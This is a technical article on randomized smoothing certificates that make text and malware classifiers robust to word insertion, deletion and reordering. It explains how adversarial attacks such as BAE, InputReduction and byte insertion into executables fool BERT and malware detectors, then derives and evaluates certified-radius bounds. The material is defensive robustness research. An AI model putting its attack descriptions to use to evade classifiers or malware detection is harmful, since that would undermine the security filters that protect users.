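# Randomized smoothing against word insertion, deletion and reordering

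## Attacks that insert, delete or reorder words, and how to measure them

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or ordinary mail, or positive or negative reviews. Small deliberate changes to the text, many of which a human reader would overlook, can change the class the model returns. A text altered in this way is called an adversarial example. One defence, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. It then uses the size of the majority to guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter that answer. The technique was first developed for image classification, where every input has the same dimensions and a change is a list of numbers added to the pixels. It has to be adapted for text, because texts differ in length and words are not numbers that can be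 adjusted by small amounts.

The early guarantees for text covered attackers who replace words, usually with synonyms. Two lines of work go further. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), designed for malware detection, smooths a classifier by deleting elements of the input at random. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to text. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead shuffles the words at random and adds noise to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Both approaches guarantee stability under changes up to a certain size, so what they guarantee depends on how one measures the size of a change.

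### Three attacks on text and one on programs

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) attacks a classifier by inserting words generated by BERT, a language model trained largely to fill in blanked-out words. The attacker needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns. The attack ranks the words of the text by how far the probability of the correct class falls when each is deleted. It then places a blank beside the most important word and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers as candidates. A separate model that scores similarity of meaning filters out candidates that take the text too far from the original. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct class most and moves to the next word in the ranking.

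In one example, adding three words turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". None of the added words is negative, but a BERT classifier changed its prediction from positive to negative. On Amazon reviews, the insertion-only version of the attack, which Zhang and colleagues call BAE-Insert, cut that classifier's accuracy from 96% to 20%.

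Garg and Ramakrishnan also give a rough idea of what a defence against replacement alone would miss. On a collection of short movie reviews, 24.3% of the test items withstood their replacement attack but were misclassified once the attacker could choose between replacing and inserting. Not every such success is fair, because some alterations also change the meaning for people. When the attack replaced a word and then inserted another, human annotators recovered the original sentiment in 79 to 84% of the altered texts, compared with 90 to 96% of the originals.

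The standard deletion attack comes from research on interpretability. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether the words that a model treats as important are the ones a person would pick. They defined a word's importance as the drop in the probability of the predicted class when that word is removed, and repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the prediction stayed the same. This reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer from the accompanying paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on the same reading task fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when they saw questions shortened this way.

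Zhang and colleagues use the same procedure, under the name InputReduction, as an attack to change the prediction, and report an average accuracy reduction of 51.78%. Deletion can therefore expose two opposite faults, since a classifier may change its answer when an unimportant word is deleted or keep its answer when no remaining words support it. A guarantee that deletions don't change the prediction addresses only the first fault.

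Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested reordering in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* by shuffling a few consecutive words chosen at random, so that "What is the most common eye color?" became "What is the common most color eye?" On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, BERT's score fell from 90.4 to 74.5 and that of ELMo, an older model, from 84.8 to 62.9. XLNet, whose training involves permuted word orders, fell less, from 92.0 to 83.1. Moradi and Samwald present the shuffling as ordinary noise rather than an attack, since the procedure doesn't search for a harmful order. An attacker who tried several orders and kept the worst would presumably do more damage. Later papers call the attack WordReorder.

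An executable file is also a sequence, with bytes in place of words. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, classifies such files as benign or malicious. An attacker who alters a malicious file to evade detection must make sure it still runs and does its work. The attacker can safely add bytes where the program never reads or executes them, or add instructions that have no net effect. Huang and colleagues note in their malware study that many attacks repeat small edits of this kind, so the total number of edits grows roughly with the number of rounds, which gives the attacker a reason to limit it. A small number of edits may be enough, since when they ran a commercial set of YARA rules, the hand-written patterns security firms use to recognise malware, on a sample of files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches.

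### From random copies to a certificate

Defences supported only by experiments with known attacks have a poor record. The RS-Del paper notes that, months before the major conference ICLR 2018 took place, other researchers had defeated the defences in six of the nine accepted defence papers. A certificate is meant to end this cycle of defence and attack by guaranteeing, for a classifier f and an input x, that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a stated neighbourhood of x. The guarantee holds however the attacker finds x′. Huang and colleagues allow an adversary who knows the model and the certification scheme and has unlimited computing power.

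Checking every text in the neighbourhood is infeasible. With a 38-word news item and a vocabulary of 50,265, both figures from the CERT-ED experiments, one insertion can produce about 2 million different texts, and two insertions about 2 trillion.

Smoothing gets around the enumeration by changing the classifier. The ordinary trained model becomes the *base classifier*. A random mechanism turns the input x into an altered copy z, and for each class y there is a probability

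p_y(x) = Pr[base classifier returns y on z].

The *smoothed classifier* returns the class for which this probability is largest. The probability of that winning class is the *confidence*, written μ.

Two inputs that are close together produce random copies with similar distributions, so the confidence cannot fall far between them, whatever the base classifier does. If the confidence starts well above the *decision threshold* ν, which is one half when there are two classes treated alike, it stays above ν for some distance. The largest distance for which one can prove this is the *certified radius*. The randomization mechanism determines how distance is measured. Random deletion leads to edit distance, and shuffling leads to a sum of position changes.

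Nobody can compute μ exactly for a text of any length. With random deletion, 38 words already have 2³⁸ possible remainders, some 275 billion. Both lines of work therefore estimate it, in a procedure that goes back to image classification:

1. Draw a batch of random copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the prediction.
2. Draw a fresh batch, usually a larger one, and count how often the base classifier returns that same class.
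3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on μ, a number that exceeds the true μ with probability at most α.
4. If the bound does not clear the decision threshold, abstain. If it does, put the bound into the formula for the radius and return the class together with the radius.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because the winning class was chosen for its high count in the first batch, so that count tends to overstate its frequency. Suppose the second batch has 4,000 copies and the base classifier labels 3,720 of them spam. The observed frequency is 0.93, but the radius is calculated from the lower bound at 95% confidence, which is about 0.923.

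Sample sizes and confidence levels vary between papers. In their work on text, Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to compute the bound at 95% confidence. If the bound doesn't support the prediction, they report it with a radius of zero. Zhang and colleagues draw 100 copies and then 100,000, at 99.9% confidence. The remaining 5% or 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound on μ wrong. When the bound is right, no input inside the radius changes the prediction, so this risk is not the chance that an attack succeeds.

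The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier inside it, so the operator has to run the base classifier on randomly altered copies of the text for every prediction. The guarantee means that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but a wrong prediction can also be certified. The usual measure, certified accuracy, therefore counts only inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least a stated radius. The base classifier also needs training on randomly altered texts, because a conventionally trained one tends to do badly on them.

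### Four distances

Four quantities recur in this literature.

*Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. It is the natural measure for word substitution.

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The sequences may differ in length.

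The *longest common subsequence* of two texts is the longest sequence obtainable from both by deletions alone. It measures overlap, but the sum of the two texts' lengths minus twice the length of this subsequence gives a distance. That distance is the minimum number of edits an attacker needs to turn one text into the other using only insertions and deletions. A substitution then counts as two edits, so this distance is at least the edit distance and at most double it.

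*Position shift* measures reordering. If the word at position i moves to position rᵢ, the shift is the sum of |rᵢ − i| over all words. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a certified radius of 100 covers reorderings with a shift of less than 100.

The scrambled question about eye color shows that the four measures can give different values even for seven words. Four positions change, so the Hamming distance is 4. The edit distance is 3, because it is enough to delete "most", replace "eye" with "most", and add "eye" at the end. The longest common subsequence has five words (for instance, "What is the common color"), so the distance based on it is 14 − 10 = 4. Four words move by one place each, so the position shift is 4.

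The measures differ much more on longer texts. The table is for a text of n different words, where n is even. Many classifiers pad texts to a fixed length with filler tokens, so where the lengths differ, the table also gives the Hamming distance after padding.

| Change | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Longest common subsequence | Position shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one word with a new one | 1 | 1 | n − 1 | 0 |
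| Insert a new word at the front | undefined; n + 1 with padding | 1 | n | n, for the old words |
| Delete the first word | undefined; n with padding | 1 | n − 1 | n − 1, for the remaining words |
| Swap two neighbours | 2 | 2 | n − 1 | 2 |
| Swap the words in every pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, ...) | n | n/2 + 1 | n/2 | n |
| Move the first word to the end | n | 2 | n − 1 | 2(n − 1) |
| Reverse the whole text | n | n | 1 | n²/2 |

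The second row shows why a guarantee in Hamming distance does not cover insertions. Its neighbourhood contains only texts of the original length, so a text with one more word lies outside it at any radius. Padding does not help, because one word inserted at the front moves every other word into the next slot and the distance becomes n + 1. A certificate with that radius would have to hold even if the attacker replaced every word of the text, which is possible only for a classifier that ignores its input. This is why Huang and colleagues remark that a single inserted word voids the substitution-based certificates. A certificate for edit distance r, however, covers everything that a Hamming certificate of the same radius covers, because r substitutions are also r edits.

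Edit distance is probably the right measure for insertions and deletions, but it is less clear that it is right for reordering. In a text of 20 words, suppose one attack swaps the first word with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, while another moves the first word to the end. The swaps are the larger change by edit distance, 11 against 2, but the smaller one by position shift, 20 against 38. A certificate of radius 5 in edit distance would therefore cover the moved word but not the swaps, while one of radius 30 in position shift would do the reverse.

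Moving a whole passage gives large values on both measures. If someone moves the 12-word closing sentence of a 200-word review to the front, a reader hardly notices. Yet if no word in the review repeats, the edit distance is 24 and the position shift is 4,512.

A small distance also does not imply a small change in meaning. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If the classes depend on sentiment, a certificate of radius 1 forces a wrong answer on at least one of these neighbours. Inserting "not" has the same effect and also takes only one edit. All four measures have this problem, but it is more serious for reviews than for malware, where the attacker's edits preserve the program's behaviour and the label should therefore stay the same.

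Edit counts also depend on the unit. The CERT-ED experiments split text into words at spaces, so mistyping one letter counts as one substitution, the same as replacing the entire word. For executables, the unit can be a byte or, after a disassembler has grouped the bytes, a machine instruction, so a limit of eight edits allows very different amounts of change depending on the unit.

For the same reason, a radius in one distance is not comparable with a radius in another. Huang and colleagues instead compare certificates by the number of texts each one covers, its *certified cardinality*. For the 38-word news item, if all its words are different, a Hamming certificate of radius 1 covers about 1.9 million texts. An edit-distance certificate of radius 1 covers about 3.9 million, because it also includes insertions and the 38 possible deletions.

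## How random deletion yields an edit-distance guarantee

RS-Del deletes each word with probability p_del, independently of the others. The base classifier receives the remaining words in their original order, with no marks where words are missing. Huang and colleagues tried three deletion rates on text, including 90%. At that rate, a copy of a 38-word news item has 3.8 words on average, and about one copy in 55 has none.

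The probabilities are simple as long as one keeps track of positions. Write p for the deletion rate and |x| for the number of words in x. The chance that exactly a given set of k positions survives is

p^(|x| − k) × (1 − p)^k.

However, deleting different sets of positions can leave the same text. "Very very good" becomes "very good" if either the first or the second word is deleted, so the probability of that copy is twice the value of the formula. Information theorists call the same random process a "deletion channel" and use it to model a line that loses symbols without marking where they were. *The Error Probability of Maximum-Likelihood Decoding over Two Deletion Channels* (2020) uses the term "embedding number" for the number of ways to get a given shorter text by deleting symbols from a longer one.

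### Why deleting words protects against inserted and replaced ones

Random deletion can defend against inserted words. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that such a defence should insert words itself. The random mechanism does not have to imitate the attack, as long as inputs a few edits apart produce similar copies. Two such inputs share most of their words in the same order, so when random deletion happens to remove the words that differ, the remaining text could have come from either input.

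Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) later introduced *AdaptDel*, a method in which the deletion rate varies with the input. They add that inputs within a given edit distance differ in length. The mechanism must therefore be able to change the length, and deletion maps long and short inputs onto common shorter ones. Deletion also reduces the compute needed to classify the copies, which random insertion would not.

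We can check this for a two-word review by listing every possible copy. At p = 0.5, every set of surviving positions is equally likely. The table compares the copies of "good film" with those of two altered versions, one with a word inserted and one with a word replaced.

| Remaining text | From "good film" | From "not good film" | From "bad film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
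| film | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| good | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| good film | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not; not good; not film; not good film | 0 | 1/8 each | 0 |
| bad; bad film | 0 | 0 | 1/4 each |

Suppose the base classifier returns "positive" for "good", "film" and "good film" but not for the empty text. Its confidence on the original review is then μ = 0.75.

If the attacker inserts "not", random deletion removes it from half of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as the copies of "good film". The confidence on "not good film" is therefore at least 0.5μ, here 0.375, whatever the base classifier returns for the other half. It is exactly 0.5μ if the base classifier returns "negative" for all four copies that contain "not".

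If the attacker replaces "good" with "bad", only the empty text and "film" can come from both reviews. The other two copies of the original, "good" and "good film", have a combined probability of 0.5. In the worst case, the base classifier returned "positive" for both, and losing them reduces the probability of "positive" from μ to μ − 0.5, here 0.25. The classifier in the example reaches this minimum if it returns "negative" for "bad" and "bad film", since "film" is then the only copy for which it returns "positive".

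Neither bound can exceed one half at this deletion rate, even if μ is 1, so p = 0.5 is too low to certify anything useful with two classes. At p = 0.9, the same reasoning gives bounds of 0.9μ for the insertion and μ − 0.1 for the substitution. However, the base classifier then sees an average of only 0.2 words of the two-word review, far too little to classify it reliably. This is less of a problem for long texts, which keep more words on average.

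### The standard argument and where it breaks down

In both examples, the bound came from finding the worst base classifier that still has confidence μ on the original text. The usual tool for this is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical testing. To apply it, we rank every possible copy z by its probability under the altered input x′ divided by its probability under the original x. The worst classifier returns the predicted class on the copies with the lowest ratios, until their total probability under x reaches μ, and some other class on the rest. The total probability of the copies in the first group under x′ is the lowest confidence that any classifier with confidence μ on x can have on x′.

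A bound obtained this way is tight, so no one can improve it without knowing more about the base classifier than μ. With Gaussian noise on images, sorting is easy because the ratio depends only on how far a copy lies along the direction from the original image to the altered one.

With random deletion, the ratio for a copy z is

p^(|x′| − |x|) × (ways to obtain z from x′) / (ways to obtain z from x).

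The first factor is the same for every copy, so the order depends only on the two counts. These are easy to calculate for one copy, but even a short news item has billions of possible copies and millions of neighbours at edit distance 1, and the order of the copies can differ from one neighbour to the next.

Huang and colleagues write that the Neyman-Pearson approach "seems insurmountable" here and blame the geometry of the edit-distance neighbourhood. In *AdaptDel* they give a more specific obstacle. They regard the likelihoods needed for the sorting as intractable because several different deletions can produce the same copy. Neither remark proves that no tractable method exists, but the deletion channel has a reputation for being hard to analyse. *Algorithms for reconstruction over single and multiple deletion channels* (2020) describes its capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably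 carry information, as a long-standing open problem.

### Point clouds, where the standard argument works

The difficulty comes more from order than from insertion and deletion. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) certifies classifiers of 3D point clouds, which are unordered sets of points sampled from the surface of an object. The attacker can also add, delete and modify points. The size of the attack is the number of points in the larger of the original and attacked clouds minus the number of points they share, so measuring it doesn't require finding a shortest series of edits.

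PointGuard classifies many random samples of k points each and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the original cloud T has n points, the altered cloud T′ has t points, and the two share a set E of points. Each sample can arise in only one way, so it has probability 1/C(n, k) when drawn from T and 1/C(t, k) when drawn from T′, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n.

Sorting is then trivial. Samples that contain a point found only in T cannot come from T′, so their ratio is zero. Samples that contain a point found only in T′ cannot come from T. All the samples drawn entirely from E have the same ratio, C(n, k)/C(t, k). The worst classifier returns the predicted class on every sample that contains a lost point, and on just enough samples from E to reach its confidence. If p_y(T) is the confidence on the original cloud, the confidence on the altered one is at least

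C(n, k)/C(t, k) × [p_y(T) − 1 + C(|E|, k)/C(n, k)].

With ten points and samples of two, there are 45 possible pairs. If the attacker moves one point, the 36 pairs without it are unchanged, so the confidence can fall by at most 9/45, or 0.2. It falls by that much if the classifier returns the predicted class for all nine pairs that contain the point before the move and for none of them after it.

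Liu and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight. For any attack size beyond the certified one, some altered point cloud and some base classifier consistent with everything known about the original cloud make the prediction change or tie. The theorem assumes that the lower bound for the winning class and the upper bound for the runner-up sum to at most 1, and that the lower bound for the winner and the upper bounds for all the other classes sum to at least 1.

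PointGuard reached a certified accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40, a collection of object models with 2,048 points each, against an attacker who can modify any 30 points. The mechanism discarded more than 99% of the input, leaving only 16 points in each sample.

A text can be turned into a set by pairing each word with its position, so that "good film" becomes {(1, good), (2, film)}. But inserting one word at the front changes the position of every later word, which can leave the two versions with nothing in common, as with Hamming distance. Without the positions, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become the same set.

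### Matching deletions through a common subsequence

Huang and colleagues avoid the sorting by comparing deletions instead of the texts they leave behind. Let w be a longest common subsequence of the original text x and the altered text x′, with one occurrence of w fixed in each text. The words in that occurrence are matched, and the others are unmatched. For "good film" and "bad film", w is "film", and each text has one unmatched word.

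Now take any deletion of x that removes all its unmatched words, and possibly some matched ones. Exactly one deletion of x′ removes all the unmatched words there and the same matched ones. Both leave the same text z, so the base classifier gives the same answer after either of them. Dividing the probability of the deletion of x′ by that of the deletion of x gives

p^(|x′| − |z|) (1 − p)^|z| / [p^(|x| − |z|) (1 − p)^|z|] = p^(|x′| − |x|).

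The length of z cancels, so the factor is the same for every matched pair of deletions. Each deletion of x′ is p times as likely as its partner if x′ has one more word than x, and 1/p times as likely if x′ has one fewer.

The rest is bookkeeping. Split the confidence on the original, μ, into a part A from deletions that remove all the unmatched words and a part B from all other deletions. Split the confidence on x′ into A′ and B′ in the same way. The matching gives A′ = p^(|x′| − |x|) × A, and since A = μ − B, the confidence on the altered text is exactly

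p_y(x′) = p^(|x′| − |x|) × (μ − B) + B′.

B and B′ depend on the unknown base classifier, so the proof replaces them with their worst possible values. B′ is a probability and cannot fall below zero, so the proof drops it. B cannot exceed the probability that at least one unmatched word of x survives, which is 1 − p^(|x| − |w|). The result is a bound for one pair of texts:

p_y(x′) ≥ p^(|x′| − |x|) × (μ − 1 + p^(|x| − |w|)).

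For "not good film", w is the whole of "good film", so the bound is 0.5 × (μ − 1 + 1) = 0.5μ. For "bad film", the lengths are equal and one word of the original is unmatched, which gives μ − 1 + 0.5 = μ − 0.5. Both agree with the enumeration. The paper writes the last exponent as half of the common-subsequence distance plus |x| − |x′|, which is the same number. (One line of the proof in its appendix has a minus sign in front of the last power of p where the derivation needs a plus; the theorem itself is correct.)

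The bound has the same form as the one for point clouds. The term p^(|x| − |w|) is the probability that a random copy contains none of the words the attacker removed or replaced, and C(|E|, k)/C(n, k) is the corresponding probability for a random sample of points.

One can also derive the pair bound in two steps, first deleting the unmatched words of x to get w, then adding the unmatched words of x′. Let a be the number of unmatched words in x. Random deletion removes all of them with probability p^a, and the copies of x in which this happens have the same distribution as the copies of w. The remaining copies of x can account for at most 1 − p^a of the confidence, so the confidence on w is at least (μ − 1 + p^a)/p^a. Similarly, random deletion removes all b unmatched words of x′ with probability p^b, so the confidence on x′ is at least p^b times the confidence on w. Multiplying the two factors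 gives the pair bound, since b − a = |x′| − |x|. Any common subsequence would give a valid bound, but the longest one leaves the fewest unmatched words, so it gives the best bound.

Setting B to zero and B′ to its largest possible value instead gives an upper bound. Huang and colleagues' extension to more than two classes uses this bound to limit how much confidence a competing class can gain. The original method uses only the winning class's confidence and, when three or more classes are treated alike, assumes that the runner-up could have as much as one half. It therefore certifies somewhat less robustness than it could when the remaining confidence is spread over many classes.

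### From one altered text to all texts within a given distance

A certificate has to cover every text within edit distance r. Huang and colleagues therefore rewrite the pair bound in terms of the number of edits of each kind:

p^(n_del − n_ins) × (μ − 1 + p^(n_sub + n_ins)).

n_del and n_ins count the deletions and insertions that turn the altered text back into the original. A word the attacker inserted therefore counts in n_del, and a word the attacker deleted counts in n_ins.

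It remains to find the combination of r edits that makes this expression smallest. Suppose that all r edits are substitutions, which gives μ − 1 + p^r. If one of the substitutions becomes a deletion by the attacker, the whole expression is multiplied by 1/p and rises. If it becomes an insertion by the attacker, the expression changes to p(μ − 1) + p^r, which is also larger, since μ − 1 is negative and multiplying it by p brings it closer to zero. The same holds for each further change, as long as the bound is positive. The worst case is therefore r substitutions, and for every text within edit distance r of the original,

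p_y(x′) ≥ μ − 1 + p^r.

At p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, three substitutions give a lower bound of 0.679. Three insertions give a slightly higher bound of 0.693, and two substitutions with one insertion give 0.684. Three deletions give 0.931. Deletions do so little harm because the mechanism already removes most words, and the original text could have produced every copy that the shortened text produces.

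The prediction is safe as long as μ − 1 + p^r is at least the decision threshold, which is 0.5 for two classes treated alike. With the same values of p and μ, the bound is 0.540 for five edits and 0.481 for six, so the certificate covers up to five edits. Because the bound rises with μ, the formula remains valid when μ is replaced by its lower bound estimated from samples.

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary. At the same confidence, the guarantee covers five edits in a tweet or a novel, but a base classifier will rarely be as confident given a tenth of a tweet as given a tenth of a novel.

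### How tight the bound is

Huang and colleagues describe their lower bound as loose and do not give a counterpart to the tightness theorem for point clouds. Some of the slack is visible in small examples.

The bound is loose partly because the proof uses a single alignment of the two texts. Suppose an attacker turns "good film" into "film good". At p = 0.5, both versions produce the empty text, "good" and "film" with probability 1/4 each, so the confidence cannot fall by more than 0.25. But the longest common subsequence has only one word. If the proof matches "good", it treats "film" as unmatched in both texts and assumes the worst case for each text separately, as if the base classifier could give two different answers to the same word. The bound for this pair is therefore μ − 0.5, although the true minimum is μ − 0.25.

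The bound for all texts at distance 2 is lower still, at μ − 0.75, because it must cover two substitutions by new words. A text that an attacker has only reordered therefore gets the same guarantee as one that has really changed twice as much.

Two substitutions can undo the swap in this example, as can one deletion and one insertion. The formula in edit counts gives μ − 0.75 for the two substitutions and μ − 0.5 for the deletion and insertion. The paper states that this formula equals the pair bound, which is slightly inaccurate because the formula gives a lower value for the substitutions. The certificate remains valid because the words that a series of edits leaves untouched always form a common subsequence, and the longest common subsequence is at least as long.

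The bound is also loose when words repeat. Suppose a message is one word repeated 100 times, and the attacker replaces one occurrence with a new word. At p = 0.5 and μ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a confidence of 0.40. The sorting is feasible here because a copy of the original is fully described by its length, and the exact minimum is about 0.44. The gap arises because the proof assumes that the base classifier can identify the copies in which the replaced occurrence had survived, when in fact those copies look like all the others.

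The bound is also tight in some cases. Suppose all the words of a text are different and the attacker replaces r of them with words that do not occur in it, as when "good film" becomes "bad film". Every copy that can come from both versions then arises in exactly one way from each, as with point clouds, and the Neyman-Pearson construction gives μ − 1 + p^r. This matches the bound up to rounding, since each copy has a fixed probability and there may be no set of copies whose probabilities add up to exactly μ.

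Therefore, no formula based only on μ and the deletion rate can give a stronger guarantee that holds for every text. Improving the guarantee would require other information, such as the repetitions in the particular text or some knowledge of the base classifier.

It is not known how much slack repetitions leave in the guarantee on real inputs. Ordinary prose often repeats function words, but an executable file of many thousands of bytes has only 256 possible byte values, so the slack is probably greater for programs than for short news items. The later work on varying deletion rates does not settle the question. After the matching step, its proof instead solves a packing problem over the number of surviving words, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as valid but not necessarily tight. With a fixed rate, the result differs negligibly from the earlier certificate.

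Deletion compares more favourably with masking. Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi developed for images, hides a fixed number of positions behind a null symbol and keeps the input's length unchanged. Its guarantee covers only substitutions. Huang and colleagues show that deletion gives at least as high a lower bound against substitutions when the two methods delete or mask the same share of the input and have the same confidence.

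For a ten-word text with 80% of the words hidden, three substitutions and μ = 0.95, the bounds are 0.462 for deletion and 0.417 for ablation. Ablation's bound is lower because it hides exactly eight words, so hiding one replaced word leaves fewer hidden places for the other two, whereas deletion deletes each word independently. With 1,000 words the two bounds differ by less than 0.001. In practice, the confidence of the two base classifiers after training probably matters more than this difference.

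Even where the bound is exact, it describes the worst base classifier compatible with μ, which may behave very differently from the one in use. With three substitutions at p = 0.9, about 27% of the copies contain at least one of the replaced words. The bound allows for a base classifier that returns the predicted class on all of those copies before the attack and on none of them afterwards. A classifier trained to judge texts from a few scattered words would presumably change its answer on only some of them, unless the attacker had found the words that decide the class. The proof treats the base classifier as a black box, so the certificate applies to any model but cannot account for this difference. Liu and colleagues suggest using knowledge about the classifier to improve their own certificate, which is already tight for a black-box classifier.

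## What determines the size of the certified radius

The radius given by the pair bound depends on which edits the attacker may make. To find it, we put r edits of the allowed kind into the bound and solve for the largest whole number r that keeps the result at or above the decision threshold ν. The table gives the results for a text with confidence μ and deletion rate p. Insertions and deletions here are changes the attacker makes to the certified text. The last column assumes two classes treated alike, with μ = 0.95, p = 0.9 and ν = 0.5.

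| The attacker may | Lowest confidence after r edits | Certified radius, rounded down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| only insert | p^r × μ | log(ν/μ) / log p | 6 |
| only delete | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p | 21 |
| only substitute | μ − 1 + p^r | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p | 5 |
| do all three | μ − 1 + p^r | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p | 5 |

If the attacker can insert and delete words but not substitute them, the bound is lowest when all r edits are of one kind, so the certified radius is the smaller of the insertion and deletion radii. If the attacker can substitute words, substitutions are the worst case, so also allowing insertions or deletions does not reduce the radius.

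### Why deletions do less harm than insertions

If the attacker inserts six words, random deletion removes all six from 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, of the copies, and 95% of those copies still receive the predicted class. The confidence is therefore at least 50.5%. A seventh insertion lowers this bound to 45.4%, so the limit is six insertions, compared with five substitutions in the earlier calculation with the same values.

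If the attacker instead deletes 21 words, the copies of the shortened text correspond to the 10.9% of the original's copies from which random deletion had removed the same words. The classifier assigned the other class to only 5% of the original's copies. Even if all of these fall within that 10.9%, they make up 45.7% of it, so the majority class stays the same. After 22 deletions they could make up 50.8%, which would change the majority class.

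An attacker who inserts or substitutes words, unlike one who only deletes them, can therefore create copies that the original could never have produced. The bound has to treat all of these copies as misclassified. The resulting difference in certified radius grows with the confidence, as these radii for a deletion rate of 99% show.

| Confidence μ | All three kinds of edit | Only insertions | Only deletions |
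|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 35 | 46 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 63 | 229 |
| 0.99 | 66 | 67 | 389 |

When confidence is just above the threshold, ruling out substitutions roughly doubles the radius. At high confidence, assuming that the attacker can only insert adds almost nothing to the radius. That assumption may be reasonable for an attacker who appends bytes to a program, but the author of a review can make any kind of edit.

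### The direction of the edits

The formulas for insertions and deletions appear the other way round in the papers. For RS-Del, Huang and colleagues list log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν))/log p under insertions and log(ν/μ)/log p under deletions, because they count the edits that turn the neighbouring text into the certified one.

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues use the same direction and interpret the certified text as the one the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered, and the neighbour as the unknown original. Suppose a mail filter classifies a message as ordinary mail with confidence 0.95 at a deletion rate of 90%. Removing up to 21 words then cannot change the prediction. So if the sender had inserted up to 21 words to get past the filter, the message would have passed without them too.

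An attacker may need only seven insertions, rather than 22, to change the prediction for a message that starts with confidence 0.95. A researcher who certifies a clean test item against a later attack has to swap the rows for insertions and deletions. The RS-Del paper can be confusing on this point because it describes the attacker's edits as going from the original file to the attacked one, while its table of radii uses the opposite direction.

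In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues count edits from the certified input to its neighbour, and note that edit distance is not symmetric when the attacker can insert but not delete, or delete but not insert. The direction doesn't matter if the attacker can do both, or can only substitute. The main results of all three papers are for Levenshtein or Hamming distance, so the difference in direction does not affect them.

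### The ceiling set by the deletion rate

Even a perfectly confident classifier has a limited radius. With μ = 1 and ν = 0.5, the radius for all three kinds of edit is

log(½) / log p, rounded down.

The number is the most words an attacker can replace while random deletion still removes all of them from at least half of the copies. If the attacker replaces more, most copies contain at least one new word, and nothing is known about how the base classifier treats those copies.

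| Deletion rate | Ceiling | Radius at μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 13 | 11 |
| 99% | 68 | 59 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 119 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 597 |

At high deletion rates, the ceiling on the certified radius is about 0.69 divided by the share of words that are kept, so halving that share doubles the ceiling. The same ceiling applies to insertions alone, but deletions alone have no ceiling, because if the classifier assigns the predicted class to every possible copy of a text, it also assigns that class to every copy of any shortened version.

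The deletion rate affects the certified radius more than the confidence μ does. At a 90% deletion rate, raising μ from 0.95 to 1 adds one edit to the radius, whereas raising the rate to 99% with μ still at 0.95 adds 54. But it is hard to keep μ at 0.95 at the higher rate, because the base classifier receives only a tenth as many words as it does at 90%.

This is impossible for short texts. If a text has no more words than the ceiling, at least half of its copies are empty, and the smoothed classifier has to return the class that the base classifier assigns to an empty text. All texts of up to six words therefore get the same class at a deletion rate of 90%, as do all texts of up to 68 words at 99%. This probably explains why CERT-ED's accuracy on news items averaging 38 words fell to 25% at a rate of 99%, which is the accuracy of giving every item the same answer when there are four equally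 common classes. Higher rates are workable for executable files because they are much longer. A file of 100,000 bytes keeps 100 bytes on average at a rate of 99.9%.

### How the number of samples limits the confidence

The estimate of μ comes from a finite number of copies, so its lower confidence bound never reaches 1. If all n copies receive the predicted class, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. At α = 0.05 this is roughly 1 − 3/n, or 0.99925 with the 4,000 copies that Huang and colleagues use.

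This reduces the radius only slightly when the attacker may make any kind of edit. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, 4,000 unanimous copies certify 137 edits instead of 138. The median radius in the malware experiments at that rate was also 137, so at least half of the files reached the largest radius that this sample size allows. Huang and colleagues would have needed a little over 4,200 unanimous copies to certify 138. At 99.9%, 4,000 unanimous copies certify up to 691 edits, and the maximum with any number of copies is 692.

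At a deletion rate of 50%, the ceiling on the certified radius is exactly 1, but reaching it requires μ = 1, which no finite sample can establish. CERT-ED's median radius at that rate was therefore zero on all five text collections.

For deletions alone, the number of samples matters much more, because the radius depends on how close 1 − μ is to zero. At a deletion rate of 90%, 4,000 copies that all get the same label certify 61 deletions, and 100,000 certify 92. Each tenfold increase in copies adds about 22 deletions to the radius. On a short text, the attacker runs out of words to delete before reaching these limits.

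For most texts, the base classifier does not give every copy the same label. At a deletion rate of 99%, the earlier spam message would have a radius of 55 using the observed frequency of 0.93, and 54 using its lower bound of 0.923. More sampling could therefore raise the radius by at most one edit, while a base classifier that recognised spam in more of the copies could raise it by up to 14.

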